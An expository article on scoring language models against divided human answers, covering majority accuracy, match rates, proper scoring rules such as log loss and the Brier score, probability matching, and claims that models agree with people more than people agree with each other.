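# Scoring a language model against divided human answers: majority accuracy, proper scoring rules and distances between distributions

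## The set-up: one question, a divided population and a model's answer

Language models often have to answer questions on which people disagree, such as whether a comment is toxic or whether abortion is wrong. Researchers commonly use one of two checks to score how closely a model's answers agree with people's. They check either whether the model gives the answer that most people give, or whether its answers spread over the options in the same proportions as people's answers do. The choice makes little difference when nearly everyone agrees, but on a divisive question a model that does as well as possible on one check may do badly on the other.

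### Population shares and the mode

In March 2025 the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked 3,605 US adults whether various behaviours were morally wrong, morally acceptable or not a moral issue. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports that 90% called an extramarital affair morally wrong, 2% called it acceptable and 7% said it was not a moral issue. The figures for viewing pornography were 52%, 15% and 32%.

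These percentages are *population shares*, the fractions of a stated group of people who choose each answer to a question. The list of shares is written p, so for pornography p = (0.52, 0.15, 0.32). The remaining 0.01 is people who gave no answer. The *mode* is the answer with the largest share, even if that share is not a majority.

The mode for both items is "morally wrong", so recording only the mode hides the difference between affairs, which nearly all Americans condemn, and pornography, on which they are almost evenly split. With two options, even a 51 to 49 split and a 99 to 1 split would produce the same record.

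The mode can also change when opinion has barely moved. Pew asked about homosexuality in March 2025 and again in May. In March, 40% said it was not a moral issue and 39% said it was morally wrong; in May, the figures were 37% and 39%. The mode changed from "not a moral issue" to "morally wrong", although no share moved by more than three points and both leads were within the sampling error.

The words "stated group" in the definition also matter, because the shares for a whole population can describe the groups within it poorly. On abortion, 47% of all US adults told Pew it was morally wrong, 21% said it was morally acceptable and 31% said it was not a moral issue. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 71% said it was morally wrong. Among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, 24% said so, and the most common answer, at 42%, was that it was not a moral issue.

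The shares also depend on which options people are offered. *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that when the polling company Gallup offered only two answers in May 2026, 49% called abortion morally acceptable and 41% called it wrong. Pew's survey had those two answers in the opposite order. The polls were a year apart and worded the question differently, so they aren't directly comparable, but even in Pew's survey, Evans and Corichi count 52% as "not wrong" when they combine the other two answers. A model that "agrees with most Americans about abortion" could therefore be giving either answer, depending on which questionnaire the researcher used.

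### One label or all the answers

People who build datasets for AI face the same choice on a smaller scale. They show a text or an image to several human annotators, who each pick a label. They usually combine these into one label by majority vote and count a model's answer as right if it matches that label. (They say "majority" even when the winning label has less than half the votes.) Alternatively, they can keep the full set of labels and treat it as the target for the model.

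Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, argues for keeping annotators' differing answers. She argues that a majority vote makes sense when the question is whether an image contains a bird, but often makes no sense when the question is whether a comment is toxic. She uses *human label variation* to mean the differences that remain when all annotators give their best judgement. These differences can arise because the item is ambiguous, the annotator is unsure, people really disagree, or more than one label is correct. On this view, disagreement carries information about the item and the people, which a majority vote discards. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) describes this view as established for subjective tasks. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) warns that a model trained and evaluated on combined labels may simply reproduce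 the majority's perspective.

A model's score depends on the choice of reference. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured how well several models agreed with each of the three human coders who labelled each text, and then with the label that at least two of the three had chosen. The texts, instructions and model outputs were the same in both comparisons. The models generally agreed more with the majority label than with the individual coders. This is roughly what one would expect, since a vote removes stray answers that a model would otherwise fail to match. But a vote removes both careless slips and sincere minority views, and one can't tell from the higher score which were removed.

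Not all of the spread in people's answers reflects differences of opinion. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates two sources of disagreement. People differ in what they believe the right label to be, and in how reliably they express that belief. If 35% of respondents tick "disagree", some of them may have misread the question. Plank accepts this, and says that telling errors from signal is an important and largely overlooked problem. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) go further in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, arguing that when annotators legitimately disagree, the spread of their answers is itself the correct target, and no single truth lies behind it. Applying that argument requires someone to decide which disagreements are legitimate.

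[Correction to the last sentence above, which came out garbled. It should read: "A good deal hangs on the word 'legitimately', since somebody has to decide which disagreements qualify."]

Small panels also make disagreement easy to miss. If 80% of a population would choose a label, three annotators picked at random will all choose it about half the time, making the item look unanimous. Singh and colleagues use one dataset with 100 annotators per item and another with fewer than seven on average, and the estimated shares are much less precise in the smaller one.

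### Reading a share as a probability

The chance that a respondent picked at random from the group says "morally wrong" is the share of the group that says so. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) use this reading in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* when they ask whether, for each question, a model's probability for a label equals how often a population of humans would pick it.

The *model distribution*, q, is the list of probabilities that a model gives to the same answers. Researchers can get it from the model's chosen answer, its next-word probabilities, repeated samples or the percentages it states when asked, and these methods can give different distributions. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pair of letters, in capitals, for the human proportions and the model's prediction of them.

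Baan and colleagues warn that people also read a model's probabilities as confidence. If a model puts 0.45 on "agree", it might mean that 45 people in 100 agree, or that the model has a 45% chance of being right. Evenly spread probabilities could describe an evenly divided public or just reflect the model's uncertainty about the answer. Here q always describes the public.

Once we treat shares as probabilities, the theory of forecasting applies even though the respondents have already answered, because the mathematics needs only an outcome that occurs with certain probabilities and a distribution stated without seeing the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a *scoring rule* as a function that gives a number to a stated distribution once one outcome is known. A rule is *proper* if stating the true probabilities scores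 at least as well, on average, as stating any other distribution, and *strictly proper* if it scores better on average than stating any other.

A pollster can put the same question to thousands of people and estimate p directly, so we can compare q with the whole of p as well as with one answer at a time. A weather forecaster can't estimate the true chance of rain on a given day this way, because that day happens only once.

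### The best response to a score

Meteorologists noticed that a score can change what forecasters say. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained of forecasters "playing the system" by working out which forecast would score well, which was often easier than working out the weather. He wanted a score that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. In his example, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. He thought a forecaster who could not tell these occasions apart should have reason to state a 30% chance of rain each time, instead of "categorically forecasting the most frequent class on every occasion", which here means forecasting no rain.

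The general idea is that every score has a *best response*, the answer that does best on average given the true probabilities. Take a question with three answers and a scoring rule S for which lower is better. The average score of a model distribution q over the population is

p₁S(q, 1) + p₂S(q, 2) + p₃S(q, 3),

where S(q, 1) is the score when the respondent gives answer 1, and so on. The best response is whichever q makes this sum smallest. (For a score that compares q with all the shares at once, it is the q with the best value of that comparison.)

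*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) shows that the forecast with the best score can be far from a sensible one. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and forecast the true mean each day. An "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The pessimist had the lowest average absolute error, by a narrow margin.

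The mean minimizes expected squared error, but the median minimizes expected absolute error, and in these data the median was well below the mean. Gneiting added a fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", who gave the best forecast for each score, and he beat the pessimist too. Gneiting advises either telling forecasters the score in advance or naming the quantity they should report and using a score that fits it.

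A model's best response to a score is the behaviour that would get the best result on it, which can be worked out mathematically from the score and p. Whether that behaviour is desirable is a separate question. A researcher who uses a model to stand in for survey respondents needs minority answers to appear at the right rate, while someone who asks a chatbot to label a thousand comments may want one label for each. On a factual question that a third of people get wrong, a model that reproduced the shares would be wrong a third of the time. People also mean different things when they say a model should respect a divided public. The best response is worth knowing in all these cases because a developer who optimises for the score moves the model towards it.

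### The worked question and four models

A made-up question makes the differences between scores easy to see. Respondents read a statement and choose "agree", "neutral" or "disagree", and the population shares are 0.45, 0.20 and 0.35. We assume these shares are exact, with no sampling error or careless answers.

The mode is "agree", though 55% of people chose something else. The median answer is "neutral", even though it is the least popular. If 100 people stood in order from "disagree" to "agree", the first 35 would disagree, the next 20 would be neutral and the last 45 would agree, so the two people in the middle would both be neutral. This matters for scores that depend on how far apart two answers are on the scale.

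Four models answer this question.

| | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population shares (p) | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 | Agree |
| One-answer model | 1 | 0 | 0 | Agree |
| Matching model | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 | Agree |
| Uniform model | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | None (tie) |
| Near-miss model | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.42 | Disagree |

The one-answer model outputs "agree" every time. This is *opinion collapse*, in which a model puts all or nearly all of its probability on one answer even though people are divided. Nobody could tell from the output alone whether the population is divided or everyone in it would answer "agree".

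The matching model gives each answer as often as people do, a property called *calibrated spread*. Over many samples, 35% of its answers are "disagree", so a user who asks once may well get a minority view.

The uniform model picks each of the three answers with probability one third. Its answers vary a lot, but the variation doesn't depend on what people in this population think.

The near-miss model is close to the population on every answer. It matches "neutral" exactly and moves seven points from "agree" to "disagree", an error about as large as a mediocre poll might make. This shift makes "disagree" its top answer, which is wrong if the reference is the majority label. The one-answer model has the right top answer but gives no probability to the answers chosen by the other 55% of the population.

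## Agreement with the majority: why the most common answer always wins

A researcher who reports that a model is "72% accurate" against human answers may have taken the model's top answer or sampled one from its distribution, and may have compared it with the majority label or with a randomly chosen respondent's answer. On a divided question these choices affect the score a great deal, but a model that always gives the most common answer gets the highest possible score with any of them.

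### Three scores that people call accuracy

*Majority accuracy* is the fraction of questions on which the model's top answer matches the most common human answer. On a single question, it is either 1 or 0.

*Sampled accuracy* checks whether an answer sampled from the model matches the most common human answer. On average, it equals the probability the model gives that answer, which in the worked question is q₁, the probability of "agree".

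The *match rate* compares a sampled answer with the answer of a randomly chosen respondent. Both are "agree" with probability p₁q₁, both are "neutral" with probability p₂q₂, and both are "disagree" with probability p₃q₃. The match rate is the sum,

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃.

The matching model gives the same answer as a randomly chosen person with probability 0.45 × 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.365. The one-answer model always answers "agree", so its probability is 0.45, the share of people who agree.

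| | Majority accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-answer model | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Matching model | 1 | 0.45 | 0.365 |
| Uniform model | 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Near-miss model | 0 | 0.38 | 0.358 |

(The uniform model has no single top answer, so its majority accuracy assumes that the researcher breaks the tie at random.)

None of these scores is a good measure of how close a model is to the population. The near-miss model is off by only seven points on two answers, yet its majority accuracy is 0, which is worse than the uniform model's. A model that always answered "disagree" would never give the most common answer. Its match rate would still be 0.35, which is higher than the uniform model's and only 1.5 points below the matching model's.

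### The best response to each score

Majority accuracy depends only on which answer the model gives the highest probability. Any distribution in which "agree" is the most likely answer scores 1, including (1, 0, 0), (0.45, 0.20, 0.35) and (0.34, 0.33, 0.33). Opinion collapse is therefore only one of infinitely many ways to get the top score. A developer who cares only about majority accuracy has no reason to prefer either the one-answer model or the matching model.

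Sampled accuracy is simply q₁, so it is highest when q₁ is 1. Any probability on the other answers lowers it.

Suppose we move a small amount of probability, ε, from "disagree" to "agree". The match rate loses 0.35ε from the people who disagree and gains 0.45ε from the people who agree, so it rises by 0.10ε. The rise is the same whatever the model's distribution was beforehand, because the match rate is *linear* in q, meaning that each unit of probability placed on an answer adds that answer's population share. Moving all the probability from "disagree" to "agree" therefore raises the match rate more than moving only some of it.

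Moving the matching model's 0.20 on "neutral" to "agree" adds 0.20 × (0.45 − 0.20) = 0.05 to the match rate. Moving its 0.35 on "disagree" to "agree" adds 0.35 × (0.45 − 0.35) = 0.035. Together these moves put all the probability on "agree" and raise the match rate from 0.365 to 0.45.

The match rate is a weighted average of the population shares, with the model's probabilities as the weights. A weighted average can't be larger than the largest share, and it equals that share only if all the weight is on answers that have it. So if one answer is more popular than every other, the only way to maximize the match rate is to put all the probability on that answer. If two answers tie for the lead, any split between those two does equally well.

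A model gets the highest match rate by collapsing completely onto the most common answer, however small that answer's lead. The size of the lead affects only how much the model gains over reproducing the human shares. If people split 51 to 49 between two answers, always giving the more popular one has a match rate of 0.51 and reproducing the shares has a match rate of 0.5002, a difference of about one percentage point. The difference is largest at a 75 to 25 split, where the match rates are 0.75 and 0.625.

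The best response can also switch abruptly, as it would have when the most common answer changed between Pew's two surveys on homosexuality.

### Which of these scores are proper

Whether a score is proper depends on how it rates a stated distribution against one respondent's answer. Majority accuracy uses the most common answer among all respondents, so we need a version of it for single respondents. The *zero-one score* is 1 if the model's top answer matches the respondent's and 0 otherwise. (Zero-one *loss* is the reverse.) Its average over respondents is the share of the population that gave the model's top answer, which is 0.45 for the one-answer and matching models and 0.35 for the near-miss model. The stated distributions that maximize this average also maximize majority accuracy.

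The zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper, as Gneiting and Raftery note. A model that reports the true shares has an average score equal to the largest share, and no other report does better. But many other reports score just as well, including one that puts all its probability on the most common answer.

The match rate is improper, because a model that reports the true shares scores 0.365 when it could have scored 0.45. Gneiting and Raftery call the same rule for continuous outcomes the "linear score" and say it is not proper "despite its intuitive appeal". The rule rewards forecasters for overstating the probability of the outcomes they think most likely.

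The match rate and the zero-one score are closely related. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) describes a way to repair an improper rule by replacing the reported distribution with the best response for somebody who believes it, then scoring that response. For a question with two answers, the paper shows that repairing the match rate produces the zero-one score. The same thing happens with our three answers. The repaired rule replaces (0.45, 0.20, 0.35) with (1, 0, 0), which has a match rate of 0.45. Reporting the true shares no longer lowers the expected score, but the rule ignores everything in the report except the top answer. Brehmer and Gneiting correct some blog posts that had called the zero-one score improper, though they agree that it has "serious limitations" as a measure of performance. Rewarding a model for reporting the shares requires a strictly proper rule such as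 log loss or the Brier score.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) shows how little majority accuracy can reveal about spread. Kohli trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on items with 100 human labels each. Across the eight versions of the model in the paper's main comparison, majority accuracy ranged only from 0.762 to 0.778, while the average squared distance between the model's distributions and the human shares ranged from 0.079 to 0.118.

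Kohli applied *temperature scaling* to a model trained on majority labels. This method makes all of a model's distributions flatter or sharper without changing which answer is most probable. The squared distance fell from 0.118 to 0.113, but majority accuracy stayed at 0.769 because it depends only on the most probable answer.

The version closest to the shares of human answers also had the highest majority accuracy, though its lead over the model trained on majority labels was not statistically significant. So majority accuracy did not push these models towards collapse, which fits the derivation above.

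A majority label can do more harm in other measures, such as *expected calibration error*, which compares a model's confidence in its top answers with how often those answers are right. Suppose 62% of people choose an answer and the model gives it a probability of 0.62. If matching the majority label counts as right, the answer is right and the model is scored as underconfident. Kohli's model scored 0.036 on this measure when trained on majority labels and 0.098 when trained on the full human shares, where lower is better. But the second version was closer to the human labels on all four measures that used the whole distribution.

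### Only equal costs always favour the mode

Zero-one loss penalizes every wrong answer equally, so the best single answer is the most common one, the mode. Gneiting (2018), in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?*, proves the converse: if the most common answer is the best one to give however the population's answers are divided, the loss must penalize every wrong answer equally.

The proof starts with a table of losses, L(i, j), for giving answer i when the respondent's answer is j. Gneiting assumes that a right answer never has a larger loss than a wrong one, and that at least one wrong answer has a larger loss than the right answer. He then simplifies the table in two ways that don't affect which answer is best. Adding a constant to every loss for a particular respondent's answer affects all the model's options equally, and multiplying the whole table by a positive number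 only changes the units. This lets him set the loss for right answers to 0 and the average loss for mistakes to 1.

With two possible answers, the scoring rule has one free parameter, c. The penalty is c for wrongly answering "toxic" and 2 − c for wrongly answering "not toxic". If a share p of people would say "toxic", the average penalty is c(1 − p) for answering "toxic" and (2 − c)p for answering "not toxic". "Toxic" is therefore the better answer when p is above c/2. For the most common answer to always be the best one, this threshold must be one half, so c must be 1.

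Suppose a moderator thinks that missing a toxic comment is four times as bad as flagging a harmless one. Then c is 0.4 and the threshold is 20%. The best label for a comment that 30% of people find toxic is "toxic", even though 70% disagree.

With three answers, the same argument applied to each pair shows that confusing two answers must carry the same penalty in both directions. Gneiting then shows that all pairs have the same penalty by writing out the inequalities that define the best answer, but there is a quicker way. If each answer has a share of one third, a tiny change in opinion could make any of them the mode. All three must therefore be equally good answers at that point, which is possible only if all the penalties are equal. With more than three answers, any two groups of three that share a pair must have the same penalty, and linking such groups extends the result to every pair.

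In the worked question, the most common answer is no longer the best one if confusing "agree" with "disagree" is twice as bad as confusing either with "neutral". Always answering "agree" then gives an average penalty of 0.20 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 = 0.90. Always answering "neutral", the least popular answer, gives the lowest average penalty, 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80.

Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, point out that many different scores have the mean or the median as their best response, but for a discrete set of answers, zero-one loss is essentially the only score whose best response is the mode. For answers on a continuous scale, they prove that no score always makes the mode the best response, even if we know that the population's answers form a single continuous peak.

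Zero-one loss treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is sometimes reasonable, but people often use it without having decided that this is what they want. Gneiting quotes the statistician David Hand as saying that misclassification loss is "rarely what users of classification methods really want", and recommends keeping the probabilities instead of reducing them to one answer.

### Probability matching

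Psychologists have studied people facing a similar choice to our models. In a typical experiment, a participant predicts over hundreds of trials whether a ball will appear on the left or right of a screen, and gets a reward for each correct prediction. If the ball appears on the left in a random 70% of trials, someone who always predicts "left" will be right 70% of the time. Many people instead predict "left" on about 70% of trials and "right" on about 30%, which psychologists call *probability matching*. They are right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, a figure calculated in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*.

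This is also the match rate of a model that reproduces the population's shares, with the ball in place of the respondent. The same loss occurs in experiments. In *Does Explicit Expectation Really Affect Preparation?*, participants predicted the next stimulus correctly 42% of the time, but would have been right 60% of the time if they had always named the most frequent one. Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, paid people according to their guesses and still found strong evidence of probability matching.

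Researchers disagree about how basic probability matching is. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* describes people as rarely choosing the best option every time. As its title suggests, it attributes this mainly to people trying the other option and giving extra weight to recent outcomes. By contrast, *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* argues that people do not match by default.

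Matching can also be sensible. *Behavioural Correlate of Choice Confidence in a Discrete Trial Paradigm* explains that always choosing the likelier option earns the most reward when the chances are fixed and each trial is independent. If the chances change over time, it helps to keep checking the other option. If a reward stays in place until someone collects it, the best strategy is close to matching.

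None of these exceptions helps a model on the match rate. The population shares are fixed and the researcher picks each respondent independently, so every minority answer the model gives lowers its expected score. Matching the shares is a mistake for the participant watching the ball, who wants to be right as often as possible. But a model that stands in for survey respondents is supposed to match them, giving 35 "disagree" answers in every 100, even though this lowers its expected score from 0.45 to 0.365.

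### People agree with each other less than with the mode

We can put a second randomly chosen respondent in the model's place. The match rate then becomes the chance that two people give the same answer, which is the sum of the squared shares,

p₁² + p₂² + p₃².

In the worked question this is 0.365, which equals the matching model's score because sampling from the population shares is the same as picking a respondent at random.

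The weighted-average argument also applies here, so the rate at which two people agree can't exceed the share who give the most common answer. The two are equal only if everyone gives the same answer or people divide equally among the answers they choose. Otherwise, a model that always gives the most common answer agrees with people more often than they agree with each other.

Based on Pew's figures, two randomly chosen US adults would agree about the morality of pornography roughly 40% of the time, while a model that always answered "morally wrong" would agree with a random adult 52% of the time. For extramarital affairs, the rates are 82% and 90%.

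Many researchers treat agreement between annotators as a ceiling on how well a model can do. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested this with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two simulated annotators labelled each item at random, using the same probabilities, and a model trained on their labels always gave the label to which it assigned the higher probability. The researchers measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive items that are found with the share of positive labels that are correct. The annotators scored 0.58 against each other, and the model scored 0.67 against them.

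Part of the model's advantage came from always choosing the likelier label, and the advantage generally shrank when Richie and colleagues made the model sample its answers. They also found that when the annotators had different thresholds for a positive label, the model learned a compromise between them and so was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. In some of these cases the model kept an advantage even when it sampled. It fell behind only in some of the settings where the annotators used information that the model lacked.

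The highest possible match rate is the largest population share, not the human rate. The human rate is the score that a perfect imitation of the population would get, so if a model's true match rate is higher, its distribution must differ from the population's. A model can also equal the human rate without imitating the population well. On the worked question, a model with the distribution (0.66, 0.34, 0) has a match rate of 0.365 but never says "disagree".

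### Claims of above-human agreement

Researchers often report that a model agrees with people more than people agree with each other. In a well-known example, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) asked GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two chatbot answers was better. The paper defined agreement as the match rate, the chance that two randomly selected judges choose the same answer. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with the human judges 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

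Zheng and colleagues rightly conclude that GPT-4's judgements "closely align with the majority of humans". Suppose that every comparison split people 89.4 to 10.6. Two people would then agree 81% of the time, and a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with a random person about 89% of the time. If some comparisons were more divisive than others but two people still agreed 81% of the time overall, that judge's figure would be between 81% and 89%. GPT-4's 85% is within that range, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 judges better than a person. Its lead was also inconsistent, since with ties included, GPT-4 was three points ahead on one turn of the two-turn conversations and one point behind on the other.

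Still, some minority answers are mistakes, and a model should get credit for avoiding them. Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's judgement when it differed from their own. People found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. That suggests a fair number of the minority votes were slips or weakly held, though some people may have deferred to a confident explanation.

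*Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports a similar result using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The average kappa between two human annotators was 0.801, and a few models scored slightly higher, at up to 0.813. The paper offers two explanations, and the kappa values are compatible with either. The models might be filtering out human errors, or they might be fitting the majority view and ignoring valid minority ones.

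Other comparisons give the model an easier target by scoring it against the human majority while scoring people against one another. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model and a group of people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. The model agreed with the human majority 72.0% of the time, which the paper describes as substantially above the 56.0% agreement between pairs of people. On average, 65.2% of the annotators were on the majority side. If the model was equally likely to side with the majority whether the vote was close or lopsided, it agreed with an individual annotator about 0.72 × 0.652 + 0.28 × 0.348, or 57%, of the time. That would reduce its lead from 16 points to about one. The true agreement rate is probably somewhat higher, because the model's choices followed the majority more closely when the majority was larger.

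A model can also have an advantage over people because it was asked a different question. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4.5 with 555 Americans who rated how appropriate it is to do things like laugh at a job interview or read in church. GPT-4.5's answers were closer to the average rating than any participant's were. But the researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average and asked the participants for their own ratings, so a participant who knew the average perfectly but held an unusual view would have scored badly.

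Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but defend the comparison, arguing that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting a shared norm rather than a personal preference. That may be partly true, but they could have tested it directly by also asking people to estimate the average rating. The study does show that the model predicts averages well, as its estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in average ratings between scenarios.

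A fairer comparison scores the humans and the model against the same kind of target. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compares both with individual human coders. Across 14 text-labelling tasks from political science, it found that recent models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. A model that always found the most common reading would normally have agreed with the coders better than they agreed with each other.

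*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) instead compares everyone with a combined label. It leaves out one human rater at a time and compares that person's ratings with the median of the remaining raters. The paper applies this method to models that grade code summaries, commit messages (short notes explaining a change to a program) and the readability of code. In all three cases, the best model from the original study scored below the human baseline overall.

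Some models still seemed to beat people on the items where people disagreed most. He et al. show that the way items are selected can create this effect. If a researcher selects items because certain raters disagreed about them, those raters will necessarily show low agreement on them, whereas the model's ratings played no part in the selection. When the researchers put a left-out human rater in the model's place, that rater showed the same apparent advantage in judging the content of contested code summaries.

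Giving people and models the same target makes the comparison fairer, but it still rewards always giving the most common answer. In the worked question, a left-out respondent would match the majority label of a large panel 45% of the time, while the one-answer model would match it every time. A model that always matched the panel's combined rating would have easily beaten He and colleagues' human baseline, so the models that scored below that baseline must often have missed the combined rating.

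## Log loss, the Brier score and other strictly proper rules

Every unit of probability that a model moves to the most common answer raises the match rate by the same amount, so the match rate is highest when that answer gets all the probability. For a score to be best at the human shares, each further unit must improve it by less than the one before, and the improvement must reach zero exactly where the model's probabilities equal the shares. Log loss and the Brier score are both losses with this property, so lower is better.

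### Why log loss is lowest at the human shares

*Log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the respondent's answer. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 0.45, its loss on a respondent who agrees is −ln 0.45, or about 0.80. (With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*.) The average over the population is

L(q) = −p₁ ln q₁ − p₂ ln q₂ − p₃ ln q₃.

Suppose we move a small amount of probability, ε, from "disagree" to "agree". The loss from people who agree falls by about εp₁/q₁, and the loss from people who disagree rises by about εp₃/q₃. The move helps only if p₁/q₁ is larger than p₃/q₃. Once all the ratios are equal, no small move helps. The shares and the model's probabilities both add up to 1, so if the ratios are equal, each must be 1.

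A full proof needs one fact about logarithms, which is that ln x is never larger than x − 1 and equals it only when x = 1. Writing Σ for the sum over the answers, we compare the loss of a model that reports p with the loss of a model that reports q:

L(p) − L(q) = Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ = 0.

So reporting p never has a larger loss than reporting q, and the two losses are equal only if every ratio qᵢ/pᵢ is 1. This is *Gibbs' inequality*. We leave any answer that nobody gives out of the sums. The inequality still holds, because any probability the model puts on such an answer leaves less for the answers people do give. The extra loss from reporting q, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*.

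### Why the Brier score is too

The *Brier score* is the squared distance between the model distribution and a vector with 1 at the respondent's answer and 0 elsewhere. For somebody who agrees, it is (1 − q₁)² + q₂² + q₃², which multiplies out to 1 − 2q₁ + Σ qᵢ². Averaging over the population gives

1 − 2Σ pᵢqᵢ + Σ qᵢ².

The sum in the middle is the match rate, so the Brier score rewards matches. It also adds a penalty for concentration, Σ qᵢ², which is the chance that two answers drawn from the model are the same. This penalty is 1 for the one-answer model and 1/3 for the uniform model.

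If we add and subtract Σ pᵢ², the average becomes

(1 − Σ pᵢ²) + Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)².

The first bracket is the chance that two randomly chosen respondents give different answers, which is 1 − 0.365 = 0.635 in the worked question. The model does not affect it. The second term is the squared distance between the model distribution and the shares. It is zero only when the two are identical, so the shares are again the unique best report.

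### The four models under both rules

| | Log loss | Excess over matching | Brier score | Excess over matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching model | 1.049 | 0 | 0.635 | 0 |
| Near-miss model | 1.061 | 0.012 | 0.645 | 0.010 |
| Uniform model | 1.099 | 0.050 | 0.667 | 0.032 |
| One-answer model | infinite | infinite | 1.10 | 0.465 |

The near-miss model comes second under both rules, even though its top answer is wrong and its majority accuracy is 0. The one-answer model comes last despite having the right top answer.

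We can see why by comparing the two models' scores for each group of respondents. For the 45% who agree, the one-answer model has a perfect Brier score of 0, while the near-miss model scores 0.60. For the other 55%, the one-answer model scores 2, the worst possible. The near-miss model scores 0.96 for people who are neutral and 0.52 for people who disagree.

Neither rule depends on which answer has the highest probability. If the near-miss model's probabilities moved gradually back towards the population's, its score would change smoothly as "agree" overtook "disagree", but its majority accuracy would jump from 0 to 1.

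### The convex curve behind every proper rule

Log loss and the Brier score are two of infinitely many strictly proper scoring rules, and one picture describes them all. The picture is easier to draw with rewards than with losses, so we flip the sign of each loss, which makes higher scores better.

For a yes-or-no question, we can plot a report's average score against the share of people who say yes. The average score of a report such as "40% yes" is a weighted average of its score when somebody says yes and its score when somebody says no, so its graph is a straight line. Each report has its own line, and the highest line at each point gives the best average score that any report can get there. The upper edge of these lines is always *convex*, which means that its slope never decreases from left to right.

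If the rule is proper, the line for "40% yes" is tangent to the edge at 40%. If the rule is strictly proper, no other report's line touches the edge there. The edge must then be *strictly convex*, curving upwards everywhere, because a tangent to a straight stretch would touch it at many points.

The construction also works backwards, so any strictly convex curve gives a strictly proper rule, as Neyman (2024) shows with a diagram in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. The score comes from the tangent to the curve at the reported probability. The tangent's height at the right-hand end is the score if the respondent says yes, and its height at the left-hand end is the score if the respondent says no. The rule is strictly proper because the tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at the point of contact.

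This is *Savage's representation*, named after the statistician Leonard Savage. Gneiting and Raftery prove rigorously that, for any number of answers and under some technical conditions, a rule is strictly proper if and only if it comes from a strictly convex function in this way. With three answers, the curve becomes a bowl over a triangle and the tangents become planes.

When the shares are p and the model reports q, its score falls short of the score for reporting p by the vertical gap at p between the curve and its tangent at q. This gap is called a *Bregman divergence*. It is the squared distance for the Brier score, whose curve is Σ pᵢ², and the Kullback–Leibler divergence for log loss, whose curve is Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

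The picture also shows why the zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper. On a yes-or-no question, its curve plots the larger of the two shares, which gives two straight lines that meet at 50%. All reports above 50% correspond to the same line, so they all receive the same score.

The *spherical score*, another strictly proper rule, divides the probability of the observed answer by the square root of Σ qᵢ². This division corrects the match rate, which the Brier score corrects by subtraction. Higher scores are better, and the matching model scores 0.604, the near-miss model 0.596, the uniform model 0.577 and the one-answer model 0.45.

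### The part of the loss that no model can remove

Under any strictly proper rule, a model's average loss is the sum of an entropy and a divergence. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, use *entropy* for the loss of a model that reports the true shares. It measures disagreement within the population, and no model can have a lower average loss. In the worked question, the entropy is 1.049 nats for log loss and 0.635 for the Brier score. The divergence is between the model's distribution and the true shares, and it is zero only when they match.

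The floor differs between questions, so comparing their raw losses can be misleading. On Pew's figures, the Brier floor is about 0.18 for extramarital affairs and 0.60 for pornography. A model that scored 0.30 on affairs and 0.62 on pornography would be much closer to the public on pornography, despite the higher score. Gneiting and Raftery make the same point about weather forecasts, whose scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same situations.

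Subtracting the floor requires an estimate of it, and estimates from small panels are too low. With n respondents per question, the floor calculated from the panel's own shares averages only (1 − 1/n) times the true Brier floor. Three respondents would give an average estimate of 0.423 for a true floor of 0.635, so even a perfect model would appear to be 0.212 away from the panel. This error adds the same amount to every model's distance on average, so it doesn't change their ranking.

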